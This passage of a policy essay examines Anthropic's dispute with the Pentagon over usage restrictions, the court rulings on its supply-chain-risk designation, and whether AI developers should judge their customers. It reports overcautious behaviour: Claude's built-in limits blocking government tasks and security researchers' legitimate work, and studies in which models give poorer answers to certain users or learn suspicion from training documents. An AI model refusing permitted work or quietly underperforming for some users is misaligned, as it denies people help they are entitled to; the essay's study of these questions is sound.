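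The clause has a reasonable purpose. A tax office or a disease-control agency shouldn't find halfway through its work that a supplier disapproves of it. Models can also refuse such work by accident, as the CDC found in 2025 when it asked questions about viruses. But GSA could deal with accidental refusals by requiring suppliers to disclose their restrictions and fix faults quickly, without making them permit every lawful use.

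### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had cut the company off without giving it a chance to respond.

The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic rose when it insisted on its restrictions, and again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for years while the Pentagon praised its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

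The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Lin thought this described covert attacks, not a company that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth's order to the Pentagon's other suppliers was even harder to defend, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

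Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The Society for the Rule of Law quotes a brief from the other case in which former senior national security officials drew the same distinction. They accepted that the Pentagon could choose another product, but argued that the Constitution bars it from punishing a company for "conscientious beliefs" about dangerous uses of its system.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

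The second designation relied on a 2018 law under which challenges go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war.

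On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering any person, hostile or not, who might manipulate a product in a way that denies the customer its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

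Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she thought Congress meant something deceptive by it. She also thought that, under the ruling, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An adversary who might sabotage a system | Any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function |
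| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| What happened to the designation? | She set it aside | It stays in force |

In the third row, the courts disagree about facts as well as law. Michael's memorandum gives both reasons, so each court could find support in it. But a contract dispute alone doesn't easily explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military supplier from dealing with Anthropic at all. That order was part of Lin's case, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the later, formal exclusion.

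The courts also emphasised different parts of the technical evidence. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes each new version in training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the opinion, Claude's built-in limits had also more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

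Both points are sound, but Katsas's applies to every developer. At a hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the case before Lin, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other such model. If opaque training makes a supplier a security risk, no other developer would have been safer for the Pentagon.

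On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026) criticised the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

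### What the courts left open

Katsas wrote that "in our Republic" the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks. He was explaining who decides what the Pentagon puts on its own systems. It doesn't follow that a company has to sell to the Pentagon, or that it would be wrong to attach conditions to a sale.

Lin's ruling doesn't show that Anthropic chose its conditions well, either. The First Amendment protects foolish criticism of the government as well as wise, so she didn't have to decide whether Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons or whether surveillance law was out of date.

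Both courts left Anthropic free to turn down the contract, but they disagreed about what the Pentagon could do in return. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. A smaller developer might drop a restriction it believed in because it couldn't survive the designation.

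### A cab-rank rule for one customer

An any-lawful-use clause protects a government customer in roughly the way the cab-rank rule protects a barrister's client. The developer gives up the right to refuse work it finds immoral, and the customer may do anything the law allows. The developer also gains a defence, because if a journalist asks why its model helped with a raid, it can say, as a barrister can, that the choice was not its to make.

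This defence is weaker for the developer. A barrister must follow the rule to practise at all, whereas a developer agrees to the clause to win a particular contract. The developer can't then blame a duty it freely accepted, as Heffernan argued about American lawyers.

The clause also protects a customer unlike the accused people Erskine had in mind. They might have found no advocate at all, but the Pentagon had other vendors, and several of them signed. A rule that protects unpopular defendants from the state has much less purpose when the state is the client.

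Even under the cab-rank rule, a barrister may turn down a case outside her competence. Amodei made a similar argument for Anthropic when he told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. An any-lawful-use clause covers work the model does badly unless a law forbids it.

A barrister also learns what the case is about before she argues it, and a judge then decides whether she is right about the law. A developer that signs the clause agrees in advance to uses nobody has described to it, and in most cases the Pentagon's own lawyers decide whether a use is lawful, often in secret. The answer can depend heavily on who decides. The administration maintained that the Maduro operation was lawful, while many international lawyers considered it a breach of the UN Charter.

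### Why elected officials should decide

Supporters of the Pentagon can accept all of this and still think Anthropic should have agreed. Their main argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the President, and Congress pays for the armed forces and can investigate them. If officials use force badly, the public can remove them. Americans didn't elect Amodei and can't vote him out if they dislike his policy on weapons.

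The argument becomes more persuasive if we imagine a developer with different views. Anthropic barred autonomous weapons because it considered them unsafe. Another company might refuse to help defend Taiwan because its chief executive feared a war with China or had factories there. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down an emergency Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, saying he didn't want his company to be complicit in a major escalation. People who admire Anthropic's refusal might not want Musk to have the same power to refuse a government.

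Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to help with something is different from forbidding it. A pacifist engineer who turns down a job at a missile factory doesn't take control of the country's defence policy. Likewise, after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with another company's model or train its own. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

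This reply works as long as there are other suppliers. If only three companies could make a capable enough model and all three refused, their directors would in effect have made national policy. Congress could then pass a law compelling them to supply it, and the Defense Production Act already gives the President some power to do this. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but didn't. Using it would have required the government to argue openly that it needed Claude for these purposes, which would have been a more democratic way to overrule Anthropic than calling the company a security risk.

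Congress has democratic authority too, not only the President and his Secretary of War. The UnPopulist argues that Anthropic was doing Congress's job by trying to prevent the abuse of AI. A critic could answer that a company should not do Congress's job. But Congress had not approved mass surveillance of Americans by AI either. Officials who say "the law allows it" may mean only that Congress has not voted on the question.

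Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more limited case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that sells the military an essential tool and then "reserves control" over lawful uses of it.

Thayer has a point about dependence, even though a complete refusal would have deprived the Pentagon of far more than two uses. Once soldiers have planned around a tool, its supplier has a kind of power over them that it didn't have before the sale. This is a good reason to demand that a supplier state its limits clearly at the start and not add to them later. It is a weaker objection to Anthropic, whose two limits were in its terms for Pentagon work from the beginning.

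### Would Claude fail in the middle of an operation?

The Pentagon also argued that a supplier with moral objections is unreliable. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. If a model helping to direct a ship's defence stalls because the task resembles something its maker forbids, sailors could die.

Anthropic has no access to the installed model, so an executive who changed his mind that night could not make Claude fail in this way. But a model trained to avoid certain tasks might mistake a permitted task for one of them and refuse it. Testing can reduce this risk but not eliminate it, as with any other fault in a model. The Pentagon could reasonably insist on a model that doesn't refuse unexpectedly and still accept two limits that exist only in the contract.

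Michael's most worrying allegation was that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

If the conversation went as Michael describes, Anthropic was offering to make its rule more flexible, which would have made it less useful to a commander. With a flat ban, she knows months in advance that she needs another tool. If she might get an exception by telephone during a missile attack, she can't plan on having Claude or on doing without it. A developer that grants exceptions for military operations therefore has to decide on them before the operation starts.

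### Why a developer might still refuse

Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, and that the people who wrote today's laws had not planned for this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Suppose an analyst needs a day to piece together one person's movements, purchases and online posts from data that an agency can buy. Profiling a million people would then take about 4,000 analysts a year. No agency would assign that many analysts to people it had no reason to suspect, so those people have some privacy even if no law protects it. They might lose that privacy if a model could do the same work in a weekend.

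"Any lawful use" would include a kind of surveillance that legislators never had to consider because it was too expensive. This concern is realistic, since American agencies have already bought phone-location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A developer's refusal can keep such surveillance limited until legislators consider it. If Congress later approves the practice with proper safeguards, the developer can change its terms.

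One objection is that a single company's refusal doesn't preserve much if its rivals accept the work. Waiting for Congress could also become an excuse to refuse indefinitely. Refusing still makes the practice more expensive and harder to keep quiet. The public debated AI surveillance in early 2026 largely because Anthropic had turned down a contract over it, and OpenAI tightened its own terms during that debate.

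Secrecy gives a developer another reason to refuse, since the people an intelligence agency watches on a classified system can rarely object. Government lawyers can also declare a practice lawful when almost nobody can disagree, as they did in the 2002 memoranda that approved waterboarding. A contract term that restricts use gives a cautious official inside the agency grounds for objecting besides her own conscience.

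Anthropic's contract term could do little more than that, since the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. An agency willing to break surveillance law in secret would probably be willing to break a usage policy too. Anthropic's bans were therefore most useful against officials who wanted to follow the rules but had very permissive ones.

The third argument for refusal is that developers know what their models can't do. Amodei said Anthropic based its proposals on how its models behave and was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. This division of labour is sensible because an air force knows which targets matter, while the company that built a model may know better how often the model mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues on similar grounds that judges should defer to officials.

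But the Pentagon also tests models on the tasks it has in mind, and it may learn things about Claude in combat that Anthropic never could. If reliability were the only problem, Anthropic could publish its error rates and let the Pentagon decide, as an aircraft maker states the maximum load. But while a pilot who overloads an aircraft endangers herself, an autonomous weapon that makes a mistake may kill bystanders who had no say in the risk. That gives the maker a reason to refuse as well as to warn.

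A developer can cite a model's unreliability to justify a ban only while the model is unreliable. If Claude became better than trained soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, Anthropic would have to drop its ban on autonomous weapons or give another reason for it. Its objection to mass surveillance would still apply to a reliable model, because a model that spied on everyone without making mistakes would be more dangerous to a free country than one that made them.

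### Was Anthropic's line too narrow?

Other critics think Anthropic refused too little. Its first ban protected only Americans, not a Venezuelan or an Iranian whose messages an American agency might collect in bulk. Anthropic can defend this boundary. A government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns against opponents and journalists, which makes it harder to remove from power. Democracies need some foreign intelligence, and gathering it carries less of that danger. But if the worry is that AI makes it easy to pry into millions of innocent people's lives, it applies to foreigners too, and they have fewer laws to protect them.

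The boundary of the weapons ban is harder to defend. It covered weapons that kill without a human decision but allowed a model to propose targets to an officer. Suppose Claude proposes 100 targets and an officer has 20 seconds to check each one. She is making a decision, but she may do little more than accept Claude's answer, like the officer who sees the border agency's ranking. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, it is probably too unreliable to choose them with so little supervision. A rule based on Anthropic's own reason would have addressed how much time and information the officer needs.

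The complaint that Anthropic acted too late is partly unfair, because its two bans predated the negotiations. But it had entered classified work with no way to check that its customer respected them. It would have had more bargaining power over monitoring in 2024, before the Pentagon saw the bans as a challenge to its authority and before rivals were ready to replace Anthropic. Freedman told lawyers to consult their consciences before accepting a client, when refusing does the client least harm, and that advice suits a developer too.

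The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court but argued that privacy shouldn't depend on the decisions of a few powerful people. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions under pressure from the Pentagon, and a future chief executive could give up the last two. This is a good reason to want a law against mass surveillance, but it doesn't justify Anthropic helping with such surveillance until there is one.

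### Whole categories, not particular operations

Anthropic refused two kinds of use, whichever part of the Pentagon wanted them and whatever the mission, and its reasons applied to each kind as a whole. Amodei stressed that the company had never objected to a particular operation, but Michael accused it of wanting to judge particular operations. Both men seem to have assumed that a supplier should not do that.

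In a war, a supplier should probably set its rules beforehand rather than judge each mission separately. A commander can work with a rule she knows in advance, but a supplier that judged each mission would have the kind of power Musk had over the Ukrainian attack. It would also usually know less about the mission than the people planning it.

But a rule that bars certain categories of use doesn't explain why the other uses are acceptable. When the Pentagon asked about the Maduro operation, Amodei said that Anthropic had no objection. He may only have meant that neither ban applied. Someone whose relative died in the raid would want to know why Anthropic thought it acceptable for Claude to be used in such operations, and the two bans don't explain that.

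Anthropic could have answered without claiming a veto over any raid. When it negotiated the 2025 agreement, it knew who the customer was and could ask which commands would use Claude, for what kinds of mission, and who would investigate if civilians died. A developer can settle such questions about a particular contract months before anyone plans an operation.

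## What is lost when companies judge their customers?

If Anthropic can ask the Pentagon which commands will use Claude and for what, it can ask a newspaper, an abortion clinic or a gun shop similar questions. Many people who want a company to question an army would not want to be questioned themselves.

### Volokh's Reverse Spider-Man Principle

In his 2023 article "The Reverse Spider-Man Principle", the American law professor Eugene Volokh warned that responsibility can bring power, reversing Spider-Man's lesson that "with great power comes great responsibility". A company held responsible for what its customers do will have to watch them, question them and turn some of them away, which gives it power over them.

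His first example dates from the early 1900s, when American officials wanted telephone and telegraph companies to cut off suspected bookmakers. Prosecutors sometimes charged companies that didn't. Some courts accepted this, but others refused. One wrote that such companies are "not the censors of public or private morals" and compared them to a railway, which may turn away a passenger who endangers others but can't refuse a man just because its staff know he is going to a bookmaker.

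Railways and phone companies had a legal duty to serve everyone, which AI developers don't have. Volokh's second case is closer to their situation. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court held that an email provider was not liable for an allegedly defamatory message that a user had sent. Prodigy was free to block messages, but the court thought the law shouldn't push it to do so, because nobody expects an email company to supervise what its subscribers write.

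In the third case, *Castaneda v. Olsher*, a tenant in a California mobile-home park was hurt in a gang shooting that involved another tenant. He argued that the landlord should never have rented to known gang members. The state's Supreme Court reasoned that landlords can't easily tell who belongs to a gang, so if they were liable for such shootings, they would turn away families because of their ethnicity, their teenage sons or the way they dressed.

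The judges in these cases recognized that illegal betting and gang violence are harmful, but they thought the police should deal with them, because the police answer to courts and a landlord with a vacant plot mostly doesn't. Volokh sees the power that companies gain as a drawback, but he accepts that making them responsible is sometimes justified anyway. Bars may not serve people who are already drunk, and American gun dealers must run background checks. But in those cases a legislature has written a narrow rule, so the seller doesn't have to guess who looks dangerous.

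### Why companies usually leave customers alone

A company that isn't responsible for its customers can often still refuse them, but Volokh gives practical reasons why it seldom does. Checking people costs money. Mistakes bring bad publicity and accusations of discrimination, and even innocent customers dislike feeling judged. Once a company drops one unpopular group, people ask why it still serves another. A company can simply answer all such demands with "We don't police our customers," and a rival can win business by promising the same.

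Holding companies responsible for what their customers do weakens most of these restraints. If every company in a market is under pressure to vet its customers, a customer who resents vetting can't avoid it by switching to a competitor. A company that makes a mistake can say that the public asked it to police people and that errors are unavoidable at such a scale. It will also have hired investigators, whose jobs depend on finding things to investigate.

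The amount of checking that counts as reasonable also tends to grow as checking gets cheaper. Until at least the late 1960s, American courts did not expect employers to run nationwide background checks on job applicants, because the checks cost too much. The legal test is still reasonable care, but the checks are now cheap, so an employer who skips one may look negligent, and people with old convictions find it harder to get work. A developer whose model can read everything a customer has published will struggle to argue that checking the customer would have been too expensive.

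### How much AI companies already see

Unlike the phone companies in Volokh's first case, which carried calls without listening to them, AI developers already scan much of what their customers write. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI wrote that its automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, which human reviewers then examined. The company banned the user but did not tell the police, because it saw no sign of a credible and imminent plan. The user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

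Canadian politicians summoned OpenAI's leaders, and the company promised to report threats sooner, even when a user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. This fits Volokh's mechanism, since the public held a company responsible for a customer and the company agreed to police its customers more. Most people would probably support the change, because a warning might have saved lives. But a lower threshold will also send the police to more people who write violent fiction or describe dark thoughts they would never act on.

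Customers lose privacy when a company monitors them, even if it never acts on what it sees. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has tested the allegation.

Developers also exclude people on a large scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 1.45 million in the previous six months. These figures don't show how often Anthropic bans the wrong person. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and spammers with many accounts probably won't. Some innocent users will also have given up without appealing.

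Competition still restrains developers to some extent. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) sent eight leading models 512 lawful but controversial prompts and found that refusals were less common than in a similar exercise in 2024. Volokh would expect this in a market where customers can leave a supplier that is too restrictive. But customers have few suppliers to choose from. Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for a company that promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and so has an interest in making this point. Excluded customers can use those models instead, though they are usually weaker.

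Volokh's argument therefore carries over only in part, because nobody can keep AI developers out of a role they already play. But a broad duty to justify every customer could push them beyond scanning messages for signs of a crime and into investigating who a customer is, whom it works with and what it believes.

### A cab-rank rule for AI

The model can judge people too. In 2026 a former trial lawyer who had trained as a barrister called for a cab-rank rule for AI, under which a model would give everyone its best help, however unpopular they were.

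The proposal came with a small experiment in which the lawyer opened five separate chats with Claude Opus 4.6, each time posing as a man who had just received an 18-month sentence for seriously assaulting his wife. The man was more sorry in some chats than in others. Whatever Claude replied, he then asked for a letter telling the court that he couldn't attend on 30 May because he had a dentist's appointment. A good lawyer would talk him out of it, because a court is very unlikely to accept that excuse and he could be arrested if he stays away.

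Claude warned all five men that the excuse would probably fail. It declined to write the letter for the remorseful men and offered them other help. It wrote the letter for the two who showed no remorse, though the least remorseful man's letter was short and bad. These two were probably worse off, even though Claude did what they asked.

This is very little evidence. The lawyer ran each version once, and a model can answer the same message differently each time, so a second run might have produced another pattern. Claude's first replies also differed, so by the time each man asked for his letter, the conversations differed in more than remorse. The model may also have matched its reply to what a man with no regrets seemed to want, a letter and no lecture, without anything like disapproval. The lawyer acknowledged that possibility and reported a similar pattern in a few other models, but gave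 no scores for them.

Larger studies do find that models treat users differently. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama by putting a short biography of the user before factual questions. The models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which summarizes the work, notes that the models also withheld information from these users more often and were more likely to talk down to them. All three models are now long out of date.

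*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested two open models on subjects such as medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. In some of these subjects, the models changed their answers to more than half the questions depending on whether the user seemed Black or white, or male or female. Some medical advice should depend on sex, but race is rarely relevant to whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

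In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained simple classifiers to read, from the internal activity of three small open models, whether the models represented the writer of a prompt as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent. Among 2,000 real prompts, those that scored as warmer and more competent got answers that another model rated more highly. This may be partly because clear, polite prompts are easier to answer. More troublingly, the models represented writers of texts in African American English as less competent and, to a smaller degree, less warm than writers of matching texts in mainstream white English. The California court worried that landlords would judge tenants by their clothes, and a model that screens customers could similarly judge them by their grammar.

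None of these studies is about morally bad users. *The Company You Keep* (Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer, testing four models on 192 messages in which people described manipulative, vain or callous behaviour and asked for approval. About 90% of replies challenged the user, and fewer than 1% were refusals. This is reassuring evidence that the models don't usually flatter such people, but the study didn't test whether the models then do worse work for these users on other tasks, such as writing a letter to a court.

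A model could also learn suspicion from what companies publish about misuse. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of one open model on invented articles and reports that gave different accounts of why people use AI. The copy trained on accounts of users who exploit others saw bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, while no other copy did so in more than 2%. Despite this suspicion, it helped much more with malicious requests than the original model did (scoring 0.27 against 0.03), and less with harmless ones (0.79 against 0.87). Kumar and colleagues produced this effect on purpose, so it doesn't follow that any commercial model behaves this way. But the hostile documents shifted the model's beliefs even when they made up only 1% of its training text.

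There is a good argument for some version of the lawyer's rule. A client can see that his barrister is bored or hostile and look for another, but the man with the dentist's appointment can't tell that he would have got better advice if he had sounded more apologetic. However, a model that had to treat everyone identically might become more cautious with everyone. If a nurse and an anonymous stranger must get the same answer about lethal doses, the developer will pick an answer that is safe to give the stranger. It would be better if what people reveal could affect whether the model helps them and what it advises, but not how well it does a task it has agreed to do.

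### Screening 300,000 businesses

A developer that tries to find its bad customers will also accuse good ones. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues report that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in 2025. Suppose 300 of them, or one in a thousand, intend serious abuse, and a screening system catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These rates are invented and fairly optimistic.

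A screening system that catches 90% of 300 abusers and wrongly flags 2% of 299,700 innocent firms would flag 270 abusers and 5,994 innocent firms. Only about one flag in 23 would be right. The system looks accurate when we test it on one firm at a time, but innocent firms are so much more common than abusers that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

So somebody has to check the flags. At ten hours per flag, this takes 62,640 hours a year, the work of about 35 full-time staff. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, the total is $7 million, or about $23 per customer, which a large developer can afford.

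The innocent firms bear a larger cost. The review's $7 million comes to just under $1,200 for each of the 5,994 firms wrongly flagged. If they lose more than that on average, their total losses exceed the cost of the review. A small company whose product depends on the model could lose that much in a day if the developer suspends its account during the review, and it also has to find someone to answer the questions. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they correctly clear 95% of the innocent firms, they still remove about 300, more than the 270 abusers they were looking for.

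The developer can reduce this harm by letting firms keep their access during the review, unless the suspected abuse is very dangerous. It could also run a second test on every firm the first one flags. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 243 abusers and about 120 innocent firms would still be flagged, so about two-thirds of the flagged firms would be abusers. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because almost any test would flag a firm that attacks banks' systems to test their defences.

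Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the 270 would have done. Questioning 22 innocent firms may be justified if it stops one attack on a hospital, but it would be a poor way to catch people who write fake restaurant reviews.

These sums apply only to a hunt for suspicious customers. A developer that asks every border agency the same questions accuses none of them.

The sums change for consumers. Here are the same rates applied to a billion people:

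| | 300,000 businesses | 1 billion consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious abusers | 300 | 1 million |
| Abusers caught | 270 | 900,000 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 5,994 | 19.98 million |
| Flags that are right | 1 in 23 | 1 in 23 |
| Reviewers needed, at ten hours a flag | 35 | 116,000 |

No developer will hire 116,000 reviewers. A developer could instead spend five minutes on each flag, which would take fewer than 1,000 reviewers, or let software decide. Either way, most people the system wrongly flags will never get a careful hearing.

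Serious abusers are probably also rarer among consumers. If one consumer in 100,000 is a serious abuser, the system catches 9,000 of them but flags about 20 million innocent people, so only one flag in roughly 2,200 is correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than one innocent person in 111,000. A developer serving the public therefore has a strong reason to block dangerous requests, whoever sends them, and to avoid judging most people's character.

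### What happened when banks had to judge customers

Banks already have to judge their customers, because governments punish them if they let criminals move money. An investigation can easily cost more than a small customer's account brings in, so banks often find it cheaper to drop whole groups of customers. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, a money-transfer company that many Somalis abroad used to support their families. Barclays said that some firms in the business lacked proper checks against money laundering. The decision would have done the most harm to families in Somalia who relied on the transfers and had nothing to do with those checks.

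Critics call it "debanking" when banks drop customers, especially if they suspect political motives. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, a programme that pressed banks to look harder at payment companies whose clients had high rates of fraud. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that banks then dropped them although they had broken no law, and the department ended the programme in 2017. In Britain, the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023. He demanded the data it held on him and found papers that included commercial reasons but also discussed his political views at length.

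In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against debanking. It directed regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason for concern about its customers, and to look for banks that had turned people away over their politics, religion or lawful business. Banks were to decide whom to serve by assessing each customer's risk individually and objectively.

The order required banks to have better reasons for each refusal, but it didn't require them to accept everyone. That complicates the use of debanking as an argument that companies shouldn't judge their customers. Under the same standard, an AI developer could refuse a customer that had used its model for fraud, but not a hunting magazine just because the developer's staff disliked its politics.

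Losing a bank account is usually worse than losing access to an AI model, because it is hard to receive wages or pay rent without an account. The difference is smaller for a company whose product runs on the model, and it may shrink for everyone else as more work depends on AI.

### Left out of Mythos

Trusted access, which limits a strong model to vetted customers, draws a different complaint because the people it leaves out usually aren't suspected of anything. When Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, it publicly named only one bank, JPMorgan Chase, though Bank of America was also testing the model, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that some banks without access wondered whether JPMorgan had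 gained an advantage.

Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted "all relevant institutions" to have the model to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). He also said misuse must be prevented. Anthropic planned to give European banks access within days or weeks, but they were still waiting in mid-May, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026).

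A bank without Mythos may lose business, and criminals with a similar tool could find its weak points before it does. Anthropic had a good reason to admit few banks at first, because every new user is another place from which the model could leak. But that doesn't explain why the first ones were American. Anthropic may not have made that choice entirely on its own. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that the US government opposed its plan to admit more companies.

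Individuals have a harder time than banks. In April 2026 security researchers complained that Claude kept blocking their work, and that one suspicious message could make it reject everything later in the conversation, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic accepts that its safeguards block some legitimate defensive work. It now verifies security professionals for three tiers of access, but people who apply on their own can get only the tier for defence, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A skilled researcher without an employer can therefore get less access than a mediocre one at a large firm. Anthropic may find firms easier to check and hold to their promises, but that reason reflects its own convenience as well as risk.

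The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that Anthropic has every financial incentive to restrict what people do with its best models and presents the restrictions as safety, though he grants that some are defensible. By contrast, the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes selective access under the same programme as a gain for the volunteers who maintain much of the software that the world depends on, because until now only rich organisations could afford the best security tools. Both accounts can be true, because a programme may help the people it admits and also suit the company that runs it.

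### Reasons for refusing as well as for selling

Volokh's principle is a strong objection to making developers liable for everything their customers do. It is a weaker objection to asking developers to give reasons, because they already have the power he feared responsibility would give them. They ban millions of accounts and decide which banks may test their own defences first. These decisions already harm excluded banks and banned researchers, and an explanation would at least give them something to dispute.

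How much is lost depends largely on whether companies must justify refusals as well as approvals. Suppose an employee must write a long memo to approve a controversial customer but can reject one by ticking a box. She will reject many customers, starting with legal but unpopular businesses, as happened with the banks. If she has to explain both decisions, rejecting a customer no longer saves her work. Since April 2026, British rules have required banks and other payment companies to give customers on new contracts 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected crime. A bank can still close the account, but it is harder for it to hide a bad reason.

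A duty of this kind has drawbacks. A fraudster who learns exactly what gave him away can hide it better next time, which is why the law often forbids banks from telling a customer that they have reported him. A company can also invent a respectable reason for its decision. To explain why it trusts a customer, a developer must know something about that customer, which could lead to the prying that Volokh warned about. The developer can limit this by asking customers what they plan to do and judging their answers, without searching their messages or looking into their politics.

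## What form could a duty to justify take?

A developer with 300,000 business customers can't write a careful justification for each of them, and for most there would be little to write. A workable duty would have to be graded. The developer would publish its reasons for serving ordinary categories of customer, and would write reasons for a particular customer only when the sale met a set condition, such as the customer having the power to detain people.

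### Published reasons for ordinary customers

A developer whose model decides refunds for a furniture shop could publish one paragraph that covers every business using the model this way. In it, the developer would explain who loses when the model makes a mistake and who can correct it. The developer should also explain where the category ends. A shop that starts using the model to decide which customers to report to the police for fraud falls outside the category, because a wrongly accused customer can lose much more than a refund.

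Publishing these reasons would change few decisions about individual businesses, but it would expose badly drawn boundaries. A developer that serves debt collectors but bans payday lenders, for example, would have to write down the difference between them and might not find one.

### Which sales need a closer look?

The most obvious trigger for a duty to justify is a customer's coercive power over people. Police forces, prisons, armies and border agencies can use force on people or detain them, and those people can't choose to deal with a different agency. A developer can usually recognise such a customer by its name, without reading any messages. This trigger also covers harmless sales, such as help with a police force's holiday rota, but a reviewer could approve a sale like that in ten minutes.

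Private organisations can also do severe or irreversible harm. A hospital has no power to arrest people, but if it uses a model to rank patients for transplants, a mistake can kill someone. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a review triggered by this kind of harm. Staff send a use of AI for "Sensitive Use" review if they can foresee serious physical or psychological injury, a restriction of human rights, or a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Reviewers received more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, and nearly 30% of them, around 130, were custom systems for customers. Microsoft is one of the world's largest software companies, so such a trigger needn't overwhelm a developer. But it depends on staff foreseeing the harm, and a salesperson who wants to close a deal has a reason to overlook it.

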